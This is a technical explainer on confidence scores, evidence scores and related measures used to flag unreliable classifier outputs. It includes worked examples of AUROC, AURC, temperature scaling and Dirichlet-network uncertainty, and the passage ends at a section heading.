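# Confidence scores, evidence scores and ensemble variance as signals of unreliable model outputs

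## Unreliable outputs and the scores used to flag them

An uncertainty score is a number that indicates how likely a model's output is to be wrong. Engineers use such scores to decide which outputs a system may act on and which should go to a person, a slower model or a safe fallback. A monitor makes this decision by computing a score for each output and raising an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. It is meant to catch misbehaviour, meaning an output or action that is wrong, unsafe or not what the model's designers intended. The idea is older than modern neural networks. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) traces it to a 1957 paper on character recognition, in which a classifier could decline to answer.

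Scores used to flag unreliable outputs include a single model's confidence, the "evidence" that some networks output for each class, the disagreement among separately trained networks, and the variation in one network's answers when random parts of it are turned off. They all face the same difficulty, which a picture of a fire truck illustrates.

### A confident mistake

*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested Inception-v3, an image classifier from Google, on images of 30 objects that a car might encounter in traffic, rendered from 3D models in many poses. The classifier labeled a fire truck in an ordinary pose "fire truck" with a probability of 0.99, but it labeled the same truck in more unusual poses "school bus" and "fireboat", each with a probability of 0.98.

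If a monitor accepts every answer with a probability of at least 0.9, all three answers pass, and no later step distinguishes the two wrong ones from the right one. A threshold of 0.985 would separate these images, but it would also hold back many correct answers, since the classifier's average confidence on ordinary views of the 30 objects was only 0.78.

The score was still of some use. Over random poses the classifier was nearly always wrong (for the median object it got about 3% of them right), but its confidence was typically 0.41 when it was right and 0.21 when it was wrong. A threshold of 0.9 would have rejected most of the errors, but also most of the correct answers.

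Later networks cope better with odd poses. Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 of them in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, and found that accuracy on such poses fell by 29.5% on average and by 14.5% for the best network. Higher accuracy means fewer errors, but it doesn't make the remaining ones easier to detect. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) still describe this weakness in deployed vision systems, which accept confident predictions automatically and so let confident errors through unnoticed.

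### What a threshold does

Let $g(x)$ be the confidence score of input $x$ and $\tau$ the threshold. The monitor accepts the model's answer if $g(x) \geq \tau$ and withholds it otherwise. For a score that increases with doubt, the inequality is reversed. Coverage is the share of answers that the monitor accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Lowering $\tau$ raises coverage but usually increases selective risk too.

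*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) gives a small example using one network, trained once, that sorted 10,000 test photographs into ten classes and got 708 wrong. Gogulapati chose the monitor's threshold on 1,000 separate labelled images, aiming for an error rate of at most 5% among accepted answers. With entropy, a measure of how spread out the class probabilities are, as the score, the monitor accepted 8,482 test images, of which 174 (2.05%) were wrong. The error rate was well below the target because the method of choosing the threshold was deliberately cautious. The 5,000 images with the lowest entropy included 8 errors, which no monitor that used this score and accepted half the images could have caught.

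The guarantee for such a threshold applies only to inputs like the ones used to set it. Jaeger and colleagues set thresholds by a similar procedure and found that the error-rate guarantee held on ordinary test images but began to fail as they corrupted the images.

### From logits to probabilities

The probabilities in these examples come from the last step of the network. For each class $k$ a classifier first produces a raw number, the logit $z_k$, which may be positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

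$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 1, the softmax gives 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The largest of these, 0.936, is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP, and it is the simplest confidence score there is. Entropy uses the whole list:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. Here it is 0.27, and the maximum for three classes is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$.

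The softmax keeps only the differences between logits, so logits of 105, 102 and 101 give the same probabilities as logits of 5, 2 and 1. Its probabilities must also sum to one over the classes the network knows, so it cannot assign any probability to "none of these".

A score between zero and one is useful as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the answers given at 0.8, for example, about 80% should be right. Gogulapati's network was overconfident on a set of 1,000 images, with a mean MSP of 0.981 and an accuracy of 92.4%. The usual summary measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

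People who see only a score may not know to question it. In 2023, a casino's face-matching system in Reno, Nevada, reported a "100% match" between a truck driver and a banned guest, according to court filings described in IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest*. Police held the driver for about 11 hours before releasing him as wrongly identified. A similarity score measures how alike two faces are by the system's criteria, so a score of 100 doesn't necessarily mean they belong to the same person.

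### Where errors come from

Some errors occur on inputs just like the training data, because the image is unclear or the network has learned the task imperfectly. Others come from distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. There are two kinds of shift, and each requires something different from a monitor.

When only the appearance of an input changes, the right answer is still one of the classes the model can choose. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that tells apes from bears and then meets a breed of ape absent from its training images. It may well answer correctly, and a good monitor should then accept the answer. The tipped fire truck is another example of changed appearance, as are blurred photographs and medical images from a different hospital's scanner. If the input instead belongs to a new class, such as a meerkat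 or a house number shown to the same classifier, any answer the model gives is wrong. A detector that only recognises unfamiliar inputs does well on the meerkat but may reject correct answers about the new breed of ape.

Uncertainty can also be classified by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the data, as when a photograph is too blurred to show whether an animal is a cat or a dog. Collecting more data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, as when a sharp photograph shows a kind of animal that was not in the training data. More data or a better model could remove this kind of uncertainty.

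The line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can fall on either side depending on the model and the features it receives. For example, a sharper camera would remove some of the cat-or-dog classifier's "irreducible" doubt. Experiments by Jaeger and colleagues are consistent with this. They compared a score meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty with one meant to isolate aleatoric uncertainty, and the epistemic score did not show the expected advantage on shifted inputs.

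### What "Bayesian" means, and why the label is unreliable

Epistemic uncertainty does have a principled treatment. Ordinary training ends with a single setting of the network's weights. A Bayesian treatment keeps a probability distribution over all possible settings instead. It starts from a prior, fixed before any data arrive, and the training data $D$ turn this into a posterior that favours the settings which explain the data well. A prediction then averages over every setting $w$, weighted by its posterior probability:

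$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

When many model settings are plausible given the data but give different predictions for an input, the averaged prediction spreads out, which signals that it may be unreliable.

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size. Gogulapati's classifier is tiny by present standards, but the integral would still run over 11,173,962 dimensions, one for each parameter. Researchers approximate it by fitting a simpler distribution to the posterior or by drawing samples from the posterior. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, a common version of the fitting approach doubles the number of parameters to learn, while sampling takes a lot of computation and is sensitive to its settings. A prior chosen for convenience can also produce unreasonable uncertainties, as Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) warn in *Simple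 and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*.

That paper proposed avoiding the whole problem by training several ordinary networks separately and averaging their predictions. It presented these deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian networks. Dropout sampling, which runs one trained network many times with random units switched off, had been introduced shortly before as approximate Bayesian inference. Researchers have since disagreed about which of these methods are Bayesian. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) lists dropout sampling among the signals available from standard non-Bayesian networks. Gillis and Trappenberg classify it as Bayesian inference and put deep ensembles in a separate family, though that family includes a 2020 variant described as approximate Bayesian ensembling. Some authors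 call ordinary ensembles Bayesian as well, arguing that averaging a handful of good networks crudely approximates the integral above.

Someone building a monitor mainly needs to know what has to run and how often, so from here on this report orders the scores by the computation they require: a single pass through an ordinary network, a single pass through a network with evidence outputs, one pass through each of several trained networks, and repeated passes through one network with dropout left on.

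### How to judge a score

Any of these scores can be tested in the same way. The example lists ten predictions, three of them wrong, from most to least confident. The last column shows the error rate if the monitor accepts every prediction down to that row.

| Rank | Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | right | 20% | 0 |
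| 3 | 0.97 | **wrong** | 30% | 1/3 = 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.95 | right | 40% | 1/4 = 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.90 | right | 50% | 1/5 = 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.85 | right | 60% | 1/6 = 0.167 |
| 7 | 0.75 | **wrong** | 70% | 2/7 = 0.286 |
| 8 | 0.70 | right | 80% | 2/8 = 0.250 |
| 9 | 0.60 | right | 90% | 2/9 = 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.50 | **wrong** | 100% | 3/10 = 0.300 |

AUROC is the chance that the score ranks a random failure as more suspect than a random success. Three failures and seven successes make 21 pairs. The failure at rank 10 has lower confidence than all seven successes, the one at rank 7 has lower confidence than five of them, and the one at rank 3 has lower confidence than two. So 14 pairs are in the correct order, and the AUROC is 14/21, or 0.67. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

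The risk-coverage curve plots the last column against coverage. Risk is zero up to 20% coverage, rises to 0.333 when the confident error is included, and falls to 0.167 as correct answers are added. It rises again at 70% coverage and ends at 0.3, the classifier's error rate without a monitor. For a finite list, the area under this curve (AURC) is the average of the risks, and a lower value is better. The ten risks here sum to 2.008, so the AURC is 0.201.

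Errors nearer the top of the ranking add more to that figure, because each error raises the risk at its own row and at every row below it. The error at rank 3 contributes 0.143 of the 0.201, while the one at rank 10 contributes 0.010. This weighting suits anyone who is most concerned about confident mistakes, but Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider it excessive.

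AURC also combines how often the classifier errs with how well the score ranks its errors. Even a perfect ranking cannot bring it to zero here, because three of the ten answers are still wrong at full coverage. Geifman and colleagues therefore subtract the lowest AURC possible at the same accuracy. With all three errors at the bottom of the list, the risks are zero for the first seven rows and then 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10, which average 0.065 over the ten rows. The excess AURC is 0.201 − 0.065 = 0.136, and it would be zero for a perfect ranking. For long lists with error rate $r$, the lowest possible AURC is close to $r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$. With ten items this approximation gives 0.050, which is too rough to use.

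None of these measures assesses calibration. Halving every confidence in the table keeps the order the same, so AUROC, AURC and excess AURC do not change, but the average stated confidence drops from 0.82 to 0.41 for a classifier that is right 70% of the time. If the seven right answers had a confidence of 0.99 and the three wrong ones 0.95, the ranking would be perfect and a threshold of 0.97 would catch every error, even though every answer stated at 95% would be wrong. Conversely, if all ten answers had a confidence of 0.7, calibration would be exact, since seven in ten are right, but the AUROC would be 0.5 and the monitor could not use the scores to separate right answers from wrong ones.

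Calibration and ranking can also diverge in practice. Gogulapati fitted one combined score to MSP and entropy, and another to those two plus a measure of how far an image's internal representation lies from typical examples of its predicted class. The second score had a slightly lower calibration error (0.019 against 0.026), though Gogulapati considers the gap too small to rely on. Its ranking was clearly worse, with AUROC falling from 0.924 to 0.881 and the number of errors among the 5,000 most trusted images rising from 8 to 34.

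## Confidence scores from a single model

MSP and entropy come from one pass through an ordinary classifier, as do three other common scores: the margin, the maximum logit and the energy. All five need almost no extra computation, since the network has to compute the logits anyway. The table gives the scores for a classifier with three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 0, which the softmax turns into probabilities of about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The last column gives the scores after adding 10 to every logit. In the formulas, $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the largest and second-largest probabilities.

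| Score | Formula | Logits 4, 2, 0 | Logits 14, 12, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | $\max_k p_k$ | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Margin | $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$ | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Entropy | $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ | 0.441 | 0.441 |
| Maximum logit | $\max_k z_k$ | 4 | 14 |
| Energy | $\log \sum_k \exp(z_k)$ | 4.143 | 14.143 |

A high value means confidence for every score except entropy. Many papers define energy with a minus sign in front, which reverses its direction.

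The names for these scores also vary. *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2020) uses "prediction confidence score" for the top probability minus the second, which is the margin, not MSP. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) instead uses the gap between the two largest logits, which is 2 in the example.

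Zhang's team used the margin to study adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Existing attack tools mostly produced failures with small margins, which a monitor could catch. The team then built a search for inputs outside the usual patterns of uncertainty. On one network, 97.5% of these got past a defence that had let through only 5.5% of the ordinary ones. A score that works on failures already collected may therefore do much worse on failures chosen to evade it.

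With two classes, MSP, margin and entropy always rank inputs in the same order, but with three or more the rankings can differ. For example, probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same MSP, but the first is more uncertain by margin (0 against 0.25) and less uncertain by entropy (0.69 against 1.04). In practice the choice often matters little. On Gogulapati's ten-class photographs, MSP had an AUROC of 0.9230 and entropy had 0.9233.

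### What the softmax discards

Adding 10 to every logit changes only the last two scores. A short identity shows why it leaves MSP alone:

$$\log \text{MSP} = \max_k z_k - \log \sum_k \exp(z_k)$$

MSP is thus the exponential of the difference between the maximum logit and the energy. In the example, 4 − 4.143 = −0.143, and $e^{-0.143}$ is 0.867. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change MSP, because the amount cancels in the subtraction.

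The overall level of the logits might still be informative. If a network usually produces a largest logit near 14, an image whose largest logit is 4 may contain little that the network has learned to recognise, even if one class is as far ahead as usual. Maximum logit and energy preserve this level, and their main use is in detecting unfamiliar inputs. (In a Dirichlet network that computes evidence as the exponential of each logit, the energy is the logarithm of the total evidence.)

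However, the level of the logits can mislead when the goal is to catch wrong answers. Logits of 10, 9.5 and 0 give a maximum logit of 10 and an energy of about 10.5, both far above the values for logits of 4, 2 and 0. But the top two classes are nearly tied, and MSP is only 0.62. Maximum logit and energy can both be high when two classes have strong support at once.

Shin and Kim compared MSP with maximum logit and energy on altered and unusual images that still belonged to classes the networks had been trained on. For the image classifier ViT-B/16, average AUROC for detecting errors was 0.854 with MSP, 0.802 with maximum logit and 0.774 with energy. For EfficientNet-B4, the figures were 0.832, 0.785 and 0.675. Maximum logit and energy, which use information that the softmax discards, therefore detected errors less well than MSP in these tests. The tests don't show how well the two scores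 would detect an image from a new class.

### Why trained networks are overconfident

Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for one training example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct class. If the first class is correct in the example with logits 4, 2 and 0, the loss is 0.143. Doubling the logits to 8, 4 and 0 leaves the answer the same but raises the probability to 0.982 and cuts the loss to 0.018. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its logits always reduces the loss further. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) notes that no finite setting of the weights then minimises the loss, and that the resulting growth causes severe overconfidence. In the experiments of *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026), training with cross-entropy produced logits about 15 times as large overall as training with squared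 error.

Mistakes on the training data would limit this growth. If the second class were correct, doubling the logits would raise the loss from 2.14 to 4.02. But large networks make few mistakes on their training data. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) reports a network that classified 95.56% of its training images correctly but only 65.96% of its validation images. Training pushed its confidence towards a level that suited an error rate of about one in 23, but it misclassified about one in three new images.

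Memorised training data cannot fully explain overconfidence. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes work showing that logistic regression, a far simpler classifier, is overconfident even with few parameters and plenty of data. It also covers a cause that applies to inputs far from the training data. Many networks use rectified linear units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is made of linear pieces, so as an input moves further out in one direction, the gaps between the logits eventually grow in proportion to the distance. The softmax then gives one class a probability close to 1, even though no training example was nearby.

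Overconfidence doesn't simply increase with size. According to the same review, a network's structure affects its calibration more than its size does, and some recent image classifiers, especially those that don't use convolutions, are among the best calibrated.

### Temperature scaling

The usual repair is to divide all the logits by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

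$$p_k^{(T)} = \frac{\exp(z_k / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. With $T = 2$, logits of 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and MSP falls from 0.867 to 0.665. The predicted class never changes, because dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in order. Engineers fit $T$ on labelled data that the network did not train on, usually by choosing the value that gives the correct labels the highest probability. Because the network makes mistakes on these data, fitting $T$ penalises overconfidence in a way that the original training did not.

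Confidence scores can need a large temperature correction. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators and found that all the general-purpose ones were substantially overconfident. The best temperatures for correcting their scores ranged from 2.7 to 9.0.

This treatment does very little for a monitor that has to separate right answers from wrong ones. With two classes it does nothing at all to the ranking. MSP is then a function of the gap $m$ between the two logits,

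$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-m/T)},$$

and for any fixed $T$ a larger gap gives a larger MSP. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) makes the same argument and finds identical ranking results before and after scaling.

Corbière and colleagues state that temperature scaling in general leaves the ranking of inputs by confidence unchanged, but with three or more classes this is only approximately true. Suppose one input has logits 10, 8 and 0 and another has logits 3, 0 and 0. The second has the higher confidence at $T = 1$ (0.909 against 0.881), but the first has the higher confidence at $T = 3$ (0.646 against 0.576). The first input has one close competing class, while the second has two more distant ones. Raising the temperature increases the weight of distant classes, so the second input loses more confidence.

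Such swaps seem to matter little in practice. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) applied temperature scaling to three networks that sorted photographs into 100 classes. It consistently reduced calibration error but left excess AURC largely unchanged. They also warn that some more flexible calibration methods damage the ranking. Histogram binning, for example, replaces all the scores in an interval with a single value, so a monitor can no longer rank the inputs within that interval.

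Temperature scaling changes which answers a fixed threshold accepts. A monitor that accepts every answer scored above 0.9 will withhold more answers after scaling with a temperature of 3, and those it accepts will come closer to being at least 90% reliable. If its operators instead set the threshold to accept 80% of answers, it will accept almost the same ones as before scaling.

### Learning to predict mistakes

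To improve the ranking, a monitor needs information that separates right answers from wrong ones with similar probabilities. Corbière and colleagues tried to learn this information. Because MSP is always the largest probability, it tends to be high whether the answer is right or wrong, so they proposed the probability of the *true* class as a better measure. In the three-class example, this is 0.867 if the first class is correct and 0.117 if the second is.

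If the true class probability, meaning the probability the model assigns to the correct class, is above 1/2, no other class can have a higher probability, so the model's answer is right. If it is below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, the answer is wrong, because the probabilities average $1/K$ and some other class must have a higher one. Between these two values, the answer can be right or wrong.

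A monitor cannot compute the true class probability in use, because it would need the correct label. The team therefore trained a second network, ConfidNet, to estimate it. ConfidNet takes the features that the classifier computes just before its final layer and passes them through five layers to produce a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between that number and the true class probability, while the classifier stays fixed. In a second stage, the team adjusted a separate copy of the layers that produce the features.

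ConfidNet beat MSP in all six of the original experiments, though often by a small amount. AUROC rose from 0.915 to 0.921 on ten-class photographs and from 0.857 to 0.863 on 100-class photographs. The journal version, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020), also reports AURC. On the 100-class photographs, ConfidNet improved AURC from 0.113 to 0.108, but dropout sampling did better, at 0.101.

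A shortage of errors in training also limits this approach, because ConfidNet learns what a mistake looks like from the classifier's mistakes, and an accurate classifier makes few. Training on separate images did not solve the problem, because the team could spare only 10% of the data and an accurate classifier made few mistakes there too. Performance dropped sharply on handwritten digits and improved very slightly on the 100-class photographs, where the classifier was much less accurate on new images.

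#### What the entropy example proves

The journal version illustrates the problem with entropy using two predictions where the first class is the true one. The correct prediction has probabilities (0.65, 0.34, 0.01), and the incorrect one has (0.34, 0.65, 0.01). Both have an entropy of 0.693, so entropy does not distinguish the correct prediction from the incorrect one.

Entropy is the same for both predictions, but so are MSP (0.65) and the margin (0.31). Any score that ignores which class is which can't separate them, so the example gives no reason to prefer MSP to entropy. The true class probability does separate them, at 0.65 for the correct prediction and 0.34 for the wrong one, but only because it uses the correct label. Even then, its guarantee doesn't cover the wrong prediction, because 0.34 is slightly above the threshold of 1/3.

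Such pairs also don't indicate a defect, because 35% of the answers a calibrated classifier gives at 0.65 should be wrong. But a monitor needs more than the sorted list of probabilities to tell these two cases apart. It could use the predicted class, if the classifier is less reliable on some classes than on others, or the features, as ConfidNet does.

Entropy's disadvantage is clearer for two real house-number images from the same work, one classified correctly and the other misclassified. The averaged predictions from dropout sampling had an entropy of about 0.79 for both. ConfidNet scored the misclassified image lower, at 0.45 against 0.89, but so did ordinary MSP, at 0.60 against 0.82.

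### Signals that repeat what MSP already measures

Another way to get more information is to change the input slightly and check whether the answer stays the same. Kalita and Singh applied six mild changes to each image, including small rotations, blur and noise, and combined the stability of the label and confidence into one score. On clean images, this score did worse than MSP for every model family. For convolutional networks with frozen features, its AUROC was 0.057 lower and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

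Their explanation starts from the gap $m$ between the two largest logits. If a disturbance changes the logits by a vector $\Delta$, the predicted label can change only if

$$m \leq \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2$$

With logits of 4, 2 and 0, the gap between the top two is 2, so the logits must move by a distance of at least 1.41 to change the prediction. Predictions that change easily are therefore mostly those with small gaps, and the gap is already known from the first pass. The disturbance can add information only if, among inputs with the same gap, the logits move further for wrong answers than for right ones. Kalita and Singh tested this directly and found an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than guessing.

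The stability score did help where something had corrupted the confidence itself, including under some kinds of image noise. When an attacker altered images slightly to cause errors, the score distinguished them from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for MSP. A value below 0.5 means that MSP usually rated the attacked images as *more* trustworthy than the clean ones. An attacker who knew about the stability check could evade it, but with far fewer successful attacks.

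### The blind spot of MSP

Shin and Kim looked for signals in the features that add to MSP. In ViT-B/16 the features of an image form a vector $\phi$ of 768 numbers. The final layer turns them into logits by $z = W\phi + b$, with fixed weights $W$ and $b$, and the softmax then gives MSP. The chain rule shows how MSP responds to a small change in the features:

$$\nabla_\phi \text{MSP} = W^\top \nabla_z \text{MSP}$$

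The right-hand side is a single vector. A small step along it changes MSP, but a small step at right angles to it has no effect, to a first approximation. In 768 dimensions, 767 independent directions are at right angles to this vector. Similarly, height on a hillside changes as you walk up the slope but not as you walk along a contour line.

This result is weaker than "blind to 767 of 768 dimensions" suggests. It holds only near a given input, and the sensitive direction differs between inputs, so a large change in the other directions can still alter MSP. It also applies to any smooth single-number score, including Shin and Kim's own, and it doesn't show that the other directions contain any information about errors. Shin and Kim accept that the argument is local and gives only a necessary condition: a signal that adds to MSP has to vary in directions where MSP does not.

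In this network, 1,000 logits can in principle preserve all 768 features, so the loss occurs when the logits are reduced to one number. In a network with fewer classes than features, the final layer also discards information. Gogulapati's classifier has 512 features and ten classes, so the features can move any distance along at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit.

#### Which feature signal adds to it

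Shin and Kim varied three design choices to find a useful signal: which part of the features to use, how to measure distance, and whether to compare an image with all the training images or only with those of its predicted class. The last choice mattered most when they used the distance score alone. Comparing within the predicted class raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points, but the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points after they combined the score with MSP. Distances in feature space largely measure how clearly an image belongs to one class rather than another, and MSP already reflects that.

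Their detector, CANARY, therefore removes the part of the features that separates the classes and scores what is left. It works as follows:

1. Take the training images that the classifier got right and find the 512 directions in which their features vary most. Remove these directions from the features of every image. For ViT-B/16 this leaves a residual with 256 dimensions.
2. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th-nearest residual among correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
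3. Convert both this distance and MSP into percentiles, using validation images that the classifier got right. A residual percentile $s_r$ of 0.02 means that only 2% of those images had a larger distance, and an MSP percentile $s_m$ of 0.02 means that only about 2% had a lower MSP.
4. Combine the two percentiles into one score, $S = w \ln s_m + (1-w) \ln s_r$, with a single weight $w$ chosen on ordinary validation images.

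Suppose two images have the same MSP percentile, 0.6, and $w$ is 0.8. If the first has a typical residual ($s_r = 0.5$) and the second an unusual one ($s_r = 0.02$), their scores are −0.55 and −1.19, so the monitor will withhold the second image first. For a tipped fire truck labelled "school bus", the score would depend partly on whether the leftover features look like those of the school buses in the training set.

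The way the distance is combined with the other signals may explain why Gogulapati's feature distance reduced AUROC. That distance covered all the features, so most of it would have been redundant. Redundancy alone would not change the ranking, but the weights for the three signals were fitted on only 1,000 images with 76 errors, and they were fitted to give accurate error probabilities rather than the best ranking. CANARY has only one weight, which Shin and Kim chose to maximise AUROC.

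#### Results on 385 shift conditions

Shin and Kim tested five image classifiers on 77 sets of shifted images each, for a total of 385 conditions. Seventy-five of the sets came from applying 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The other two contained natural photographs that are hard to classify and artistic renditions such as drawings. CANARY's excess AURC was as good as or better than MSP's in 382 conditions, and its AUROC was as good or better in 379. Its AUROC was never more than 0.0002 below MSP's. CANARY had the best excess AURC of the 20 detectors in 308 conditions.

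The improvements were frequent but small. Average AUROC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for ViT-B/16 and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for EfficientNet-B4. The largest gain in the main results was from 0.813 to 0.841, for EfficientNet-B4 on the renditions. The 385 conditions are far from independent, since most use altered copies of the same photographs. The results are good evidence that adding the residual does little harm, which is useful for a method that takes about 50 microseconds per image, but most of the confident errors remain.

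CANARY's design prevents it from detecting some misclassified images, because it has no basis for flagging an image whose residual is typical of the wrong class.

#### Why the gains shrink as MSP improves

CANARY helped most where MSP had ranked errors poorly on ordinary validation images. Shin and Kim call this the headroom law, and they illustrate it with two versions of ViT-B/16 that shared an architecture and initial training but differed in their final training. In the first version, MSP had an AUROC of 0.878 on ordinary images, and CANARY's average gain on the shifted images was 0.08 percentage points. In the second, MSP's AUROC was 0.865 and CANARY's average gain was 0.42 points. The second version was also the more accurate classifier, at 85.1% against 84.5%, so a more accurate network doesn't necessarily have a more useful confidence score.

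The first version gained less partly because its better ranking left fewer pairs to correct. But its distance to a perfect AUROC on ordinary images was only about a tenth smaller than the second version's, while its gain was five times smaller. According to Shin and Kim, the more important reason is that the two signals overlap, so the residual adds less where MSP already ranks errors well. The fitted weights are consistent with this, since MSP received 0.95 of the weight in the first version and 0.80 in the second.

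The comparison rules out architecture as the cause, but it doesn't isolate MSP's quality as completely as Shin and Kim suggest, because the final training may have changed the features as well as MSP. They say they observed the law but have not derived it mathematically. A developer can use it to estimate whether a feature signal is worth adding by measuring MSP on ordinary labelled images.

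## Evidence scores from Dirichlet networks

A classifier may give three classes a probability of one third each either because the input resembles all three or because it resembles none of them. Softmax probabilities are the same in both cases, but a Dirichlet network's output can differ. For each class, the network produces a non-negative number, called the evidence, which is meant to measure how much support it has found for that class. Like MSP, the resulting scores need only one pass through one network.

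Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, took the idea from subjective logic, a calculus for opinions that leaves room for "I do not know". An opinion divides one unit of belief among the $K$ classes and a remainder that belongs to no class. If $e_k$ is the evidence for class $k$, then

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

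Here $b_k$ is the belief mass of class $k$ and $u$ is the vacuity, the share of belief left unassigned for lack of evidence. The belief masses and the vacuity sum to one. The $\alpha_k$ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities. Its mean gives the network's ordinary class probabilities, $\hat p_k = \alpha_k / S$, and a larger $S$ concentrates the distribution more tightly around that mean.

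The parameters behave like counts. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021) explain in *Prior and Posterior Networks* that updating a Dirichlet distribution on labelled examples means adding one to a class's parameter for each example of that class. Evidence of 27 therefore stands for 27 imaginary examples on top of a starting count of one per class. Most of these networks don't actually count examples, however. They learn to output the number, and whether it really measures evidence depends on the training.

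### Scores for missing and conflicting evidence

Vacuity does not distinguish evidence that all points to one class from evidence that points several ways. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data*, pair it with dissonance, which compares the belief masses with each other:

$$\text{diss} = \sum_i b_i \, m_i, \qquad m_i = \frac{\sum_{j \neq i} r_{ij} \, b_j}{1 - u - b_i}, \qquad r_{ij} = \frac{2 \min(b_i, b_j)}{b_i + b_j}$$

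Here $r_{ij}$ is the balance between classes $i$ and $j$, which is 1 when they have equal belief and 0 when only one of them has any. The term $m_i$ is the average balance between class $i$ and the other classes, weighted by their belief. A class adds nothing to dissonance if no other class has any belief. Since no balance exceeds 1, dissonance cannot exceed the total belief mass, $1 - u$, so it can be high only when vacuity is low.

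Two further scores treat the Dirichlet distribution as if it were a crowd of classifiers, each with its own class probabilities. The expected entropy is the average entropy of those probabilities:

$$\bar H = \sum_k \frac{\alpha_k}{S} \left[ \psi(S+1) - \psi(\alpha_k + 1) \right]$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function. For whole-number parameters the bracket is simply $\frac{1}{\alpha_k + 1} + \dots + \frac{1}{S}$. The mutual information score is the entropy of the mean prediction minus this average, $I = H(\hat p) - \bar H$. It is large when members of the crowd disagree and small when they agree, even if they agree that the answer is a toss-up.

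With three classes, the scores come out as follows:

| Evidence | Class probabilities | Vacuity | Dissonance | Entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1 | 0 | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 |
| (27, 0, 0) | 0.933, 0.033, 0.033 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.291 | 0.263 | 0.028 |
| (9, 9, 9) | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.099 | 1.066 | 0.033 |

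Evidence of (0, 0, 0) and (9, 9, 9) gives the same class probabilities, so MSP, margin and entropy cannot distinguish them, but vacuity and dissonance can. Şensoy (2021) uses this pair in *Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning* to illustrate a classifier of cats, foxes and fossas (cat-like animals from Madagascar). Conflicting evidence that is split less evenly gives an intermediate dissonance, such as 0.6 for (18, 9, 0).

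The table suggests that mutual information can distinguish an unfamiliar input from a conflicting one, although Zhao and colleagues write that it cannot because it is low for both. The unfamiliar input's value of 0.265 is low on a scale that can approach 1.10, but it is eight times the conflicting input's 0.033, and a monitor only has to rank the inputs.

### Unfamiliar inputs and mix-ups

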